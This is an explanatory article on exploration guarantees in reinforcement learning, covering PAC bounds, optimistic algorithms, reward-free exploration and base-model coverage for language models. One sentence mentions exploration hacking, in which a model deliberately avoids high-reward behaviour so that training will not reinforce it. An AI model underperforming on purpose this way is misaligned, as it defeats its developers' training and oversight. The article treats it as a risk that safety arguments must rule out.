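# Exploration guarantees in reinforcement learning: what would show that a policy has exhausted its high-reward options

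## Exploration, reward and what "exhausted" can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models. Because it improves only on behaviour the system has tried, a system can finish training with a high score without ever having tried something that would have scored much higher. An exploration guarantee is formal or empirical evidence that the system has missed little reward in this way. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) made such evidence a required step in a hypothetical argument that an AI system is safe, but wrote that they did not yet know how to get it.

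### A language model and a checker

Suppose a language model is given a set of mathematics problems with known answers. It writes a response to each problem, and a short program compares the final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small version of this experiment with a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, and only a response with that final answer receives a reward of 1.

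The policy is the rule the system uses to choose what to do. Here it is the network, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and so to every possible response. The reward function scores behaviour; here it is the checker. The expected reward of a policy π, written J(π), is the average score over problems and over the responses the policy would write. If the checker returns 1 or 0, J(π) is the average success rate.

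If π* is the best policy, the suboptimality gap of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π). If the best policy would solve 90% of the problems and a model solves 60%, the model's gap is 0.3. Developers can estimate J(π) by sampling responses and counting how many are correct. They can't sample from π*, so an exploration guarantee has to bound J(π*) another way.

Clay and colleagues, like many developers, trained on the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the language fluent, but it means a policy can be the best possible under the penalised score without earning the most reward possible.

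Exploration means trying behaviour whose reward is not yet known. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) contrasts it with exploitation, which means repeating actions that already work well. Exploring without doing damage is a separate problem. For example, a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges.

Coverage is how much probability, or how many visits, the collected experience gives to the behaviour that matters. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it against the base model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. They divide the probability of a response under the best policy (with a drift penalty of the same kind) by its probability under the base model, and take the largest ratio over all problems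 and responses. If the best policy always writes a certain proof and the base model writes it once in a thousand tries, the ratio is 1,000. That is also roughly how many responses someone would have to draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance.

### The learner makes its own data

Supervised training uses examples written by someone else, while reinforcement learning uses outputs sampled from the current policy, so an output the policy does not sample cannot earn a score. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) states that "the policy can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled."

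GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, shows the mechanism. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the update shifts probability toward the correct response. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, and *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group then provides no learning signal.

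Clay and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models to produce one exact movie quotation, with reward only for the full string. They estimated each model's chance of producing it from 10,000 samples, before and after training:

| Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

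About a quarter of groups of eight samples contain a success when the success rate is 3.52%, compared with about 4% of groups when the rate is 0.48%. The largest of the four models learned nothing because its samples never contained the quotation.

The reward in that experiment was all or nothing, which is much of the reason for the failures. A response that depends on ten choices, each with even odds, comes out right once in 1,024 tries on average, and the checker gives no credit for getting nine right. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for intermediate steps on the AIME problem, their base model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with only 10.2% after training with the plain checker. Partial credit of that quality is rarely available, however, and they built theirs around the known solution to a single problem.

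Success can also narrow the search. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 1% of its responses use a rarer correct method. Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that a group of N responses produces an update but contains no example of the rare method:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

where μ is the overall success rate and τ the rate of the rare method. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01 this comes to 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare method. The sizes in between, which are the affordable ones, mostly strengthen the common method and can take probability from the rare one. On this problem no reward need be lost, since both methods score 1. The loss comes if the rare method is the one that would have worked on harder problems.

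A learner can settle on the worse option even when there are only two. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) considers a choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0, under an update rule that first subtracts a fixed negative number from every reward. This makes the worse action's adjusted reward positive, so the action becomes more likely each time the learner takes it. The paper proves that the learner has a positive probability of choosing it forever.

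### Four meanings of "exhausted"

A developer who says that training has exhausted the high-reward options could be making any of four claims:

1. No better policy exists.
2. No better policy exists that this network could represent.
3. No search within the available compute would find a better policy.
4. No small change to the policy improves it.

Each claim roughly implies the ones below it, and none implies the ones above.

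A network with a cap on the length of its responses cannot write a proof longer than the cap, however well it is trained. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) studies policies that are restricted in what they can observe, such as those of a team of agents that each see only their own state. The best policy of that kind may do much worse than the best unrestricted policy. Much of the theory avoids this gap by assuming that the class under study contains the optimal policy, which is called realizability. Foster and colleagues also make this assumption.

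The network may also be able to represent a better policy that would take too many samples to find. For a simplified class of models, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm in their framework must draw from the model. The bound is about as large as the coverage ratio, unless the drift penalty is strong enough to make the problem easy. If the base model produces the best response once in 10¹² tries, training may stop far short of the optimum even if the algorithm is good. A claim that a policy has exhausted its high-reward options in this sense applies only to a given sampling budget, and a larger budget can make it false.

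The claim that no small change to the policy would raise reward is the easiest to support, but it is also the weakest. Most training methods work by policy gradient: they estimate which small adjustment to the network would raise expected reward, make it, and repeat. When no adjustment helps, measured reward stops rising. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) gives an example in which this happens at the lower of two reward peaks. The policy picks a number on a line, with the lower peak at +1 and the higher one at −2. Training starts from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 24% of initial tries land within half a unit of the lower peak and about 6% within half a unit of the higher one. The updates move the policy towards +1, and it settles there.

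Once the policy has settled, it has effectively stopped searching. If the bell curve has narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.3 around +1, fewer than one try in 10¹⁵ will fall anywhere near −2. Small shifts to either side of +1 lower the reward, so the claim about small changes holds. The stronger claims are false, because a bell curve centred on −2 would be a better policy. That policy was not hard to find either. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution that started out almost uniform over the range, the same training method found the higher peak. They add that a uniform start does not solve the problem in general, because a wide region of fairly good actions can still draw the policy away from a very narrow region of the best ones.

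Noisy sampling does not appear to fully explain why a learner can settle on a smaller reward when a larger one is available. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports a test on a five-by-five grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. The learner followed the exact gradient, with no sampling error, and about 25% of random starting points still led to the smaller reward.

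DeWeese and Qu give an even smaller example of the failure and explain its cause. A system has two states, left and right. Moving between them costs 2, staying left costs 1 per step and staying right costs nothing. The policy must choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states, and future costs count for 20% less with each step. Always choosing left has an expected cost of 5.4, and always choosing right has an expected cost of 1.2. But a slight increase in θ from "always left" raises the expected cost, because a single move to the right costs 2 and the move back costs another 2. The right-hand state lowers the total cost only if the policy chooses "right" several times in a row. When θ is tiny, the probability of two such choices is of order θ², which is too small to affect the gradient. A proof method that helps only after several unfamiliar steps would be hard to find for much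 the same reason.

A language model is rarely at an exact local optimum, because it gives every response a nonzero probability. But in the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, training pushes on each response in proportion to the probability it already has. A correct answer with a probability of one in a billion therefore has almost no effect on the updates, so training looks finished even though the model hasn't learned to give that answer.

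Buhl and colleagues distinguish these claims in their safety argument. Their system consists of two models that debate each other, so they speak of an equilibrium, a state in which neither model can gain by changing its policy. They want a proof that efficient models can reach a global equilibrium, and separate grounds for thinking that training could find it in realistic time. They accept diminishing returns from training, together with reasonable-looking outputs, as evidence of only a local equilibrium. They call for exploration guarantees to show that the equilibrium is also global, and they concede that they have no good evidence against training getting stuck.

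### What a run of failures shows

The most direct check is to sample the model many times and look for something better. If the model's true success rate on a problem is p, the chance that a checker rejects all n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Clay and colleagues recorded a rate of 0.00% for Qwen3-8B in 10,000 samples, which by the same rule is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.03%.

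These bounds are weak compared with the scale of training. An answer with a 0.1% chance per try has a probability of 0.999^1024, or about 36%, of never appearing in 1,024 tries. In a million training samples, the same answer would appear about 1,000 times. A search that looks thorough can therefore miss behaviour that training would sample and reward many times.

The estimate of a thousand appearances in a million samples assumes that the model can use the behaviour on every problem, as it could with a general trick or a flaw in the checker. But a training run spreads its samples over many problems. With 10,000 problems, each gets 100 tries, and an answer that solves only one problem and has a 0.1% chance per try goes unseen about 90% of the time. The rate also changes as the policy changes, so a bound from samples of the base model does not carry over to the later stages of training.

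Two standard measures build on repeated sampling. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted it from earlier work. To estimate it without bias, they draw n ≥ k samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and average 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A problem with one correct program in 200 samples counts as 0.5 in the pass@100 average. Their code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100, so a single-try score can greatly understate what a model can produce.

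Best-of-n means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a random search, without further training, for high-reward output, and warns that a larger n is riskier when the scorer is flawed. With a reliable checker, the success rate of best-of-n is pass@n. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. It measures coverage by how often a response from the target policy is at least n times more likely under that policy than under the model. This quantity depends on a distribution that nobody can write down, so in general developers cannot estimate it directly.

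Researchers disagree about what would show that a policy has exhausted its high-reward options. Some accept only a theorem that bounds the suboptimality gap with high probability under stated assumptions. Others hold that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the base model already produces at some detectable rate, so heavy sampling from the base model shows what training can reach. A more practical view is that a training curve that follows its forecast and then flattens is sufficient evidence that little reward remains. Buhl and colleagues instead ask whether the model is forgoing reward it could have earned, including through exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids high-reward behaviour so that training does not reinforce it.

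## The view that only a proof will do

Learning theorists hold that an exploration guarantee should be a theorem that uses the record of what the learner has tried to put an upper bound on the suboptimality gap. Nobody can sample from the best policy π*, so they assign every untried option the highest reward that the data so far allow. The best policy can't earn more than the resulting total, so that total is an upper bound on J(π*), and it falls only as the learner tries more options. The main attraction of this approach is that the bound stays high if the learner stops exploring, even though the training curve flattens.

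### The setting and the guarantee

The theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the step, the current state and the action. For example, a robot in a building with 100 rooms might have four possible moves in every room and ten moves per episode, so S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and the total reward is at most 10. The robot doesn't know in advance where a move will take it. Theorists call such a problem tabular, because a table with an entry for each step, state and action can hold everything the learner needs.

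An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if it stops and returns a policy π̂ such that

P[ J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for every MDP of the kind under study. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the robot's final policy would fall short of the best one by at most half a point, in at least 95% of runs. This is an approximate version of the strongest sense of "exhausted", that no better policy exists.

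*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) traces the definition to a 1994 paper by Fiechter. It contrasts this definition with a notion that later became more common, in which the algorithm never has to stop and the theorem only limits how many episodes use a policy more than ε short of the best. That guarantee is of little use to a developer who has one trained policy and wants to know whether it falls short by more than ε.

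### Optimism under uncertainty

Suppose first that there are only two actions and no states to move between. The learner has taken action A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives 95% intervals of 0.56 to 0.64 for A and 0.20 to 0.80 for B. A learner that compared only the averages would keep taking A. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends of the intervals and takes B, because B's true average could be as high as 0.80.

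The same intervals bound the gap. If the learner settled on A now, it would miss at most about 0.25, the distance from the bottom of A's interval to the top of B's. If B still averages 0.50 after 1,000 tries, its interval narrows to 0.46 to 0.54 and lies wholly below A's. Unless one of the intervals is wrong, A is then the better action and the learner can stop searching.

In an MDP the worth of an action also depends on where it leads. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, describe how the standard optimistic algorithm, UCBVI, deals with this. It repeats four operations in every episode:

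1. Count how often the learner has taken each action in each state at each step, and where it went next. The fractions serve as estimated transition probabilities.
2. Give every state and action a bonus that shrinks as its count n grows, roughly as 1/√n.
3. Work backwards from the last step. The optimistic value of an action is its reward, plus its bonus, plus the average optimistic value of the states it seems to lead to, with a cap at the most reward still obtainable.
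4. Play the episode, choosing in each state the action with the highest optimistic value.

If the robot has never tried a move in a particular room at step 3, the bonus is infinite and the cap sets the move's value at 8, the most the robot could earn in the eight moves that remain. The backward calculation raises the value of earlier moves that lead to that room. The robot therefore plans a route to the untried move at the start of the episode, a route it would rarely follow by wandering at random. The bonus falls with each visit, so if the move turns out to be poor, the robot goes elsewhere.

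When the bonuses are large enough, the optimistic value of the starting state is, with high probability, an upper bound on J(π*). The learner can compute a lower bound on its current policy's value with a similar backward calculation that subtracts the bonuses and uses the policy's own actions instead of the best ones. The suboptimality gap is at most the difference between these bounds, and the learner can compute both from counts it already has.

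Wide bonuses keep the learner exploring for longer than it needs to. Zamir and colleagues reduce them by letting their logarithmic factor shrink as visits accumulate. Their algorithm is the first whose expected regret, the total reward it forgoes while learning, matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant over long runs. But its upper estimates of value can now fall below the true optimum, so they can't by themselves prove that exploration is complete, even though the algorithm explores efficiently.

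### Certificates and stopping rules

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) makes upper and lower bounds on reward part of the algorithm's output. Before each episode k, the algorithm gives the policy it is about to use, an interval for that policy's expected reward, and a number ε_k that bounds the policy's suboptimality gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals and gap bounds hold for the entire run. An algorithm could meet that condition by always reporting the largest possible gap, so the definition also limits either the sum of the ε_k or the number of episodes in which ε_k exceeds a given threshold.

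Dann and colleagues have in mind uses such as drug treatment, where each patient is an episode. A doctor could step in when the certificate for an unusual patient is too weak. A bound on regret would not help the doctor, because it limits the total shortfall over many patients without identifying the ones the algorithm treated badly.

A developer who cares only about the final policy needs a rule for when to stop exploring. In *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) collect data with an optimistic policy and, after every episode, compute a bound on the gap between its value and the optimal value. They stop when the bound is at most ε and return the current policy. They compare this with a cruder method, which runs a low-regret algorithm for a fixed time and returns one of its policies at random. If δ is the allowed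 probability of failure, the number of episodes needed grows as 1/δ² for the cruder method and as log(1/δ) for theirs. At δ = 0.05, those factors are 400 and about 3.

According to *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani and Proutiere, 2021), any stopping rule must wait until the data rule out every MDP in which the truly best policy would not be optimal. This takes few samples when the other policies are far worse and many when they are close, so Al Marjani and Proutiere derive a separate lower bound on the number of samples for each problem, whereas most earlier work had one bound for the hardest problem of a given size. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. Even then, finding the ideal division of samples requires solving a non-convex optimization problem, which they replace with an approximation that is easier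 to compute.

Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that needs only ordinary episodes from a fixed starting state. It searches for a rival model by drawing MDPs at random from a distribution over models that fit the data, until it finds one in which the current policy is not optimal. It then explores where the rival and the estimated model differ most. The algorithm stops when a long enough series of draws produces no rival.

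Kone and Jamieson prove that, for exact identification (ε = 0) of a unique best policy, the expected number of episodes approaches the problem's own lower bound as δ goes to zero. They ran all their experiments without the stopping rule, so the results show how fast the algorithm finds the best policy but not how reliably it would stop at an ordinary confidence level such as 95%. The algorithm's largest advantage over optimistic algorithms came in a problem where the learner has to take poor-looking actions to reach some of the states it needs to learn about. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) extends the older type of stopping rule to an objective that accounts for risk as well as average reward. Its algorithm stops on a computed bound much like that of Ménard and colleagues.

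A 95% interval designed for one fixed sample size will miss the true value more than 5% of the time if an analyst checks after every observation and stops when the result seems clear. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. The method starts with a list of candidate policies and drops one when its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. The analyst chooses the probability that the best candidate is never dropped. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but with the inverse square of the margin between the best candidate and the runner-up.

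Molitor's method works on data that someone else has collected, as long as the policy that collected it had some chance of taking every action a candidate policy would take. A developer could use it to pick the best of 20 trained policies and stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. But the result wouldn't show whether training had missed a policy outside those 20 that earns more reward.

### Exploring before the reward is known

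The learners above explore where reward might be high. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) instead separates exploration from reward. In an exploration phase, the learner moves through the environment and records states and actions without seeing any reward. In a planning phase, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone.

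For each state and step, their algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm to learn to get there. It saves all the policies from these runs and changes each one to act at random once it reaches its target. Finally, it collects data by repeatedly picking a saved policy at random and playing it for an episode.

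Some states are nearly unreachable under any policy, and Jin and colleagues show that the learner can ignore them. They call a state significant if some policy reaches it with probability above ε/(2SH²), which is 0.000025 for the robot with ε = 0.5. The robot has 1,000 combinations of room and step. Ignoring one that is below the threshold loses at most 10 points, with at most that probability. Even if all 1,000 were below the threshold, ignoring them would lower the expected reward by at most 0.25, or half the tolerance.

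In a significant state, no policy takes any action more than 2SAH times as often as the data-collecting mixture does. For the robot, this factor is 8,000, so if some policy makes a certain move in a certain room in 80% of episodes, the mixture makes that move there in at least one episode in 10,000.

The same data serve any reward function because a policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state and the reward it gets there. The exploration phase collects enough data to estimate these frequencies accurately enough that a policy's value in the estimated model is within ε of its true value, simultaneously for every policy and reward function. A policy that is near-optimal in the estimated model is therefore near-optimal in the real environment. Evaluating the best policy, planning, and evaluating the chosen policy each add an error of at most ε, so the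 chosen policy's value is within 3ε of the optimum.

Kaufmann and colleagues reach the same goal more directly. They compute one error bound that holds for every policy under every reward function, always choose the action where the bound is largest, and stop when its value at the starting state is below ε/2. The calculation doesn't use rewards, so the data remain usable if developers later correct the reward function.

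### What the guarantees cost

For a single known reward function, the tabular rate is SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, that is 400,000/0.25, or 1.6 million episodes, which is 400 for each of the 4,000 entries in the robot's table.

In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove that any PAC algorithm needs on the order of (H³SA/ε²)·log(1/δ) episodes on the hardest problems when transition probabilities can differ from step to step. Zamir and colleagues derive the first algorithm to match this bound up to constants in some regimes. So for tabular problems, theorists know how the number of episodes needed in the worst case scales.

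The rates for stronger guarantees are higher. The table applies each one to the robot, again without constants and logarithms:

| Guarantee | Rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal policy for one reward (Ménard and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | 1.6 million |
| Gap certificate of at most ε (Dann and colleagues) | SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε | 80 million |
| Any later reward (Ménard and colleagues) | S²AH³/ε² | 160 million |
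| Any later reward (Jin and colleagues) | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

Theorists describe results by their leading term, the one that dominates as ε goes to zero, but at practical tolerances it can be the smaller term. In this example, the leading term in Dann and colleagues' result is 160,000 episodes, and the other term is 500 times as large. The leading term is larger only when ε is below 1/(SH), or 0.001, and at that threshold both terms are about 40 billion episodes.

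Constants matter even more. The theorem of Ménard and colleagues for a single reward applies only when ε is at most 1/S², which is 0.0001 for 100 states. It multiplies the rate by 5904·e²⁶, or about 10¹⁵, and by a squared logarithm. The bound that their algorithm computes as it runs is also loose. It includes the term 36H²β/n, where n is the number of visits to a table entry and β = log(3SAH/δ) + S·log(8e(n + 1)). With δ = 0.05, that term alone is about 6 after a million visits, and the robot can earn at most 10 in an episode. The figure of 1.6 million shows how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but today's certificates would not let the robot stop after that many episodes.

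The number of episodes required depends partly on conventions. If ε is a share of the maximum total reward, the rate's dependence on H falls from H³ to H. The remaining H arises because each step may have its own transition probabilities. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assume the same transitions at every step and a total reward of at most 1, and prove a reward-free rate in which H appears only inside logarithms. For the robot, this rate gives about 16 million episodes instead of 160 million. The main obstacle is therefore the number of states, which no change of units removes, rather than episode length itself.

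### The combination lock

Jin and colleagues point out that simple random exploration can take exponential time, and theorists often use a combination lock to show why. In the version that Kone and Jamieson test, ten states are arranged in a row. In each state, one of three actions moves the learner forward, with a 1% chance of sending it back to the start instead, and the other two always send it back to the start. Only the last state gives a reward.

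A simpler lock has four actions, ten steps and no slips. A learner that acts at random gets all ten steps right with probability (1/4)¹⁰ per episode, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. A learner that can see its position and knows that the lock has no randomness can repeat the steps it already knows, then try a new action at the next position. Each position takes at most four tries, so 40 episodes are enough. Optimism produces this behaviour because the untried action at the furthest known position has the highest optimistic value.

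If the position is hidden, the learner sees only whether the lock is open after ten steps. A failed attempt then rules out one code and gives no information about the other million. In the visible lock, every history that ends at position 5 is the same state, so the learner can pool what it learns from them. Without the position, it has no grounds for treating any two histories alike, so its states are the roughly 1.4 million possible histories of up to ten actions, and most of the counts are zero.

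In this case, the ceiling on J(π*) correctly stays at 1 while any codes are untried, because one of them may open the lock. A learner with a permitted failure rate of 5% would still have to try about 95% of the codes, or 996,000. No algorithm can avoid this, because the information that made the shortcut possible is gone.

The kind of partial credit that Clay and colleagues gave restores some of it by, in effect, showing the learner its position. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a more general method, which rewards a response according to how many points of a reference solution it reaches. Such rewards make a known solution much easier to find, but they can't show that no better solution of a different kind exists, because the reference covers only one route.

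### Language models as decision processes

*Hista and Numca* (2026) sets out the usual way to treat a language model as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The reward comes only at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as the formulation behind most current training.

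With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of ten tokens. A training run that sampled a billion different ones would have tried about one in 10³⁸, and real responses are often thousands of tokens long. A guarantee that relies on visiting every state is therefore unattainable.

Language models raise difficulties besides size. The learner in the robot's building spends its episodes finding out where moves lead. A language model's transitions are known in advance, since adding a token always has the same result, so exploration can only reveal which responses the checker rewards. Jin and colleagues set aside states that are hard to reach, but that isn't possible here. For any sequence of tokens, there is a policy that writes it with certainty, which makes every sequence significant.

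If the checker returns only 1 or 0 and we assume nothing else, the problem is a combination lock with 10⁴⁷ codes and no feedback on partial progress. If a model solves 60% of its training problems, the upper bound on what any policy could achieve stays at 100%, and the certified gap stays at 0.4, however long training lasts. A policy could reach that bound on problems with known answers by storing the answers. The bound is correct, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to continue training.

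### Assumptions that shrink the problem

Theorists can get a bound that doesn't grow with the number of states only by assuming that states resemble each other in some known way, so that experience in one is evidence about others. The simplest such assumption is the linear MDP. In a linear MDP, a known function describes each state-action pair with d numbers, and rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in those numbers (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*).

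The dimension d then replaces the number of states. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an algorithm whose leading term is d²H⁵/ε² episodes. With d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, this term is 160 million, whether there are a thousand states or 10⁴⁷. A further term in their bound is larger at this tolerance, at about 1.4 trillion. They also find that reward-free exploration needs no more episodes than exploration with a known reward, apart from factors of H, whereas in the tabular case it needs S times as many.

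The linear assumption fails for a language model in the usual formulation, where every combination of prefix and next token leads to a different state. A linear map from d numbers can produce at most d such unrelated states, so d would have to be about as large as the number of sequences. A developer could redefine the state, for example as a learned summary of the text, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that such methods work at moderate model sizes. The guarantee would then depend on the summary keeping all the information that matters for reward.

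More general measures of structure start from a set of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the future reward from every state. A candidate is wrong if its prediction in one state disagrees with the reward received there plus its prediction for the next state. The size of the disagreement is the Bellman error. A large grid can record each candidate's average Bellman error on each policy's data, with a row for every policy that might collect data and a column for every candidate. The Bellman rank is the rank of this grid, which is the smallest number of rows that can be linearly combined to produce all the others. If it is 15, data from a small number of well-chosen policies can expose every wrong candidate, even when there are billions of states.

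The Bellman-Eluder dimension relaxes the requirement that the grid have low rank. It is the length of the longest series of data sources in which each source can reveal an error that all the earlier ones would have missed. Steier describes it as the broadest of these conditions under which learning stays tractable, and also lists witness rank, a related measure, as one of them.

These measures differ between the two versions of the lock. When the position is visible, all the data concern about ten states, so the rank is small. When it is hidden, a candidate that predicts a reward for one code is wrong only on data from that code or one very close to it, so the rank is on the order of the number of codes. The theory gives the right answer in both cases, provided it is known whether the position is visible.

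That knowledge is hard to get from data. Many of the results require Bellman completeness, which means that if you take any candidate value function and compute the values implied by its predictions for the next step, the result must also be in the set of candidates. Steier writes that this can rarely be checked in practice, and warns that applying linear bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce misleading confidence. He suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and testing whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with episode length.

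The test can detect a bad model of the region that the random policy visits. But a thousand random episodes on the four-action lock have only about a 0.1% chance of including a success. Without a success, a value function that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly and passes the test. An exploration guarantee needs the assumption to hold in regions the learner has not visited, and data can't confirm it there.

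A theorist can reply that all other evidence also depends on assumptions about untried behaviour, and that a theorem at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and the question is then which assumptions about language models are believable. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a base model that already gives most of its probability to sensible text. Foster and colleagues measure difficulty by that model's coverage, so the bound no longer depends on the 10⁴⁷ possible sequences.

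## The view that the base model sets the limit

Many researchers hold that, for language models, the evidence to look for is how much probability the base model gives to high-reward responses. Training can strengthen responses that the base model already gives a reasonable share of probability, but it will probably miss those the model almost never writes. As support for this view, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites comparisons in which base models, given enough attempts, often catch up with their trained versions.

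The simplest measure of this is the average number of draws it takes to see a best response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages this number over all problems and shows that the fraction of problems on which best-of-n fails is at most that average divided by n. But a few very hard problems can dominate the average. If a model gets 99 problems right half the time and one problem right once in a million tries, the average is about 10,000 draws, although a typical problem takes only two on average.

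### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues, in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that is less sensitive to such outliers. Let π_T be a target policy that earns high reward and π̂ the base model. The coverage profile at scale N is

Cov_N(π_T ‖ π̂) = P[ π_T(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random problem and y is a response that the target policy writes to it. This is the share of the target's responses that the base model makes at least N times less likely, so a smaller value is better.

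Suppose the target policy always writes one particular correct solution to each problem. The base model writes that solution once in 20 tries on 90% of problems, once in 5,000 tries on 8%, and once in 10 million tries on the remaining 2%. Then Cov_100 is 10% and Cov_10,000 is 2%. The hardest problems add 2% to each figure, and they would still add 2% if the base model wrote their solutions even less often.

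Chen and colleagues show that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-n. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M·log(1/ε) draws per problem bring the expected reward to within Cov_M + ε of the target's. In the example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 921 draws leave a shortfall of at most 11 percentage points. With M = 10,000, about 92,000 draws reduce it to at most three. The bound counts uncovered solutions as lost, but the base model writes any solution covered at scale M at least once in M tries on average, so a long enough series of draws will almost certainly include it.

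They also show that good coverage is necessary, but only in the worst case. An example is a reward function that gives 1 to every response that the base model is at least 2N times less likely to produce than the target policy is, and 0 to all others. The target policy's average reward is then Cov_2N. Best-of-n with N draws finds a rewarded response at most half as often, so its average reward is lower by at least half of Cov_2N. A real checker may also accept responses that the base model often produces, in which case poor coverage of one target policy does no harm.

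This matters for reasoning tasks, where many derivations lead to the same answer. Chen and colleagues define a weaker version of the profile that compares only the probabilities of final answers. This version is enough for best-of-n when the checker uses only the answer, and it can show much better coverage than the profile for whole responses.

### Why a lower loss can mislead

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its training text. Developers can measure it easily, so it is tempting to treat a model with lower cross-entropy as a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the model, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, the average of log(π_D/π̂), where π_D is the distribution that produced the data. The coverage profile describes how often the same quantity is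 very large. A small average limits the number of very large values, and from this Chen and colleagues derive an estimate of the draws that best-of-n needs to come within ε of the best reward:

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

The estimate assumes that the data distribution itself often produces correct responses. With a KL divergence of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, N is about e⁵, or 148 draws. Halving ε raises it to about 22,000. But the divergence is a sum over tokens, so it usually grows with the length of the response. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and with ε = 0.1 the estimate becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ draws.

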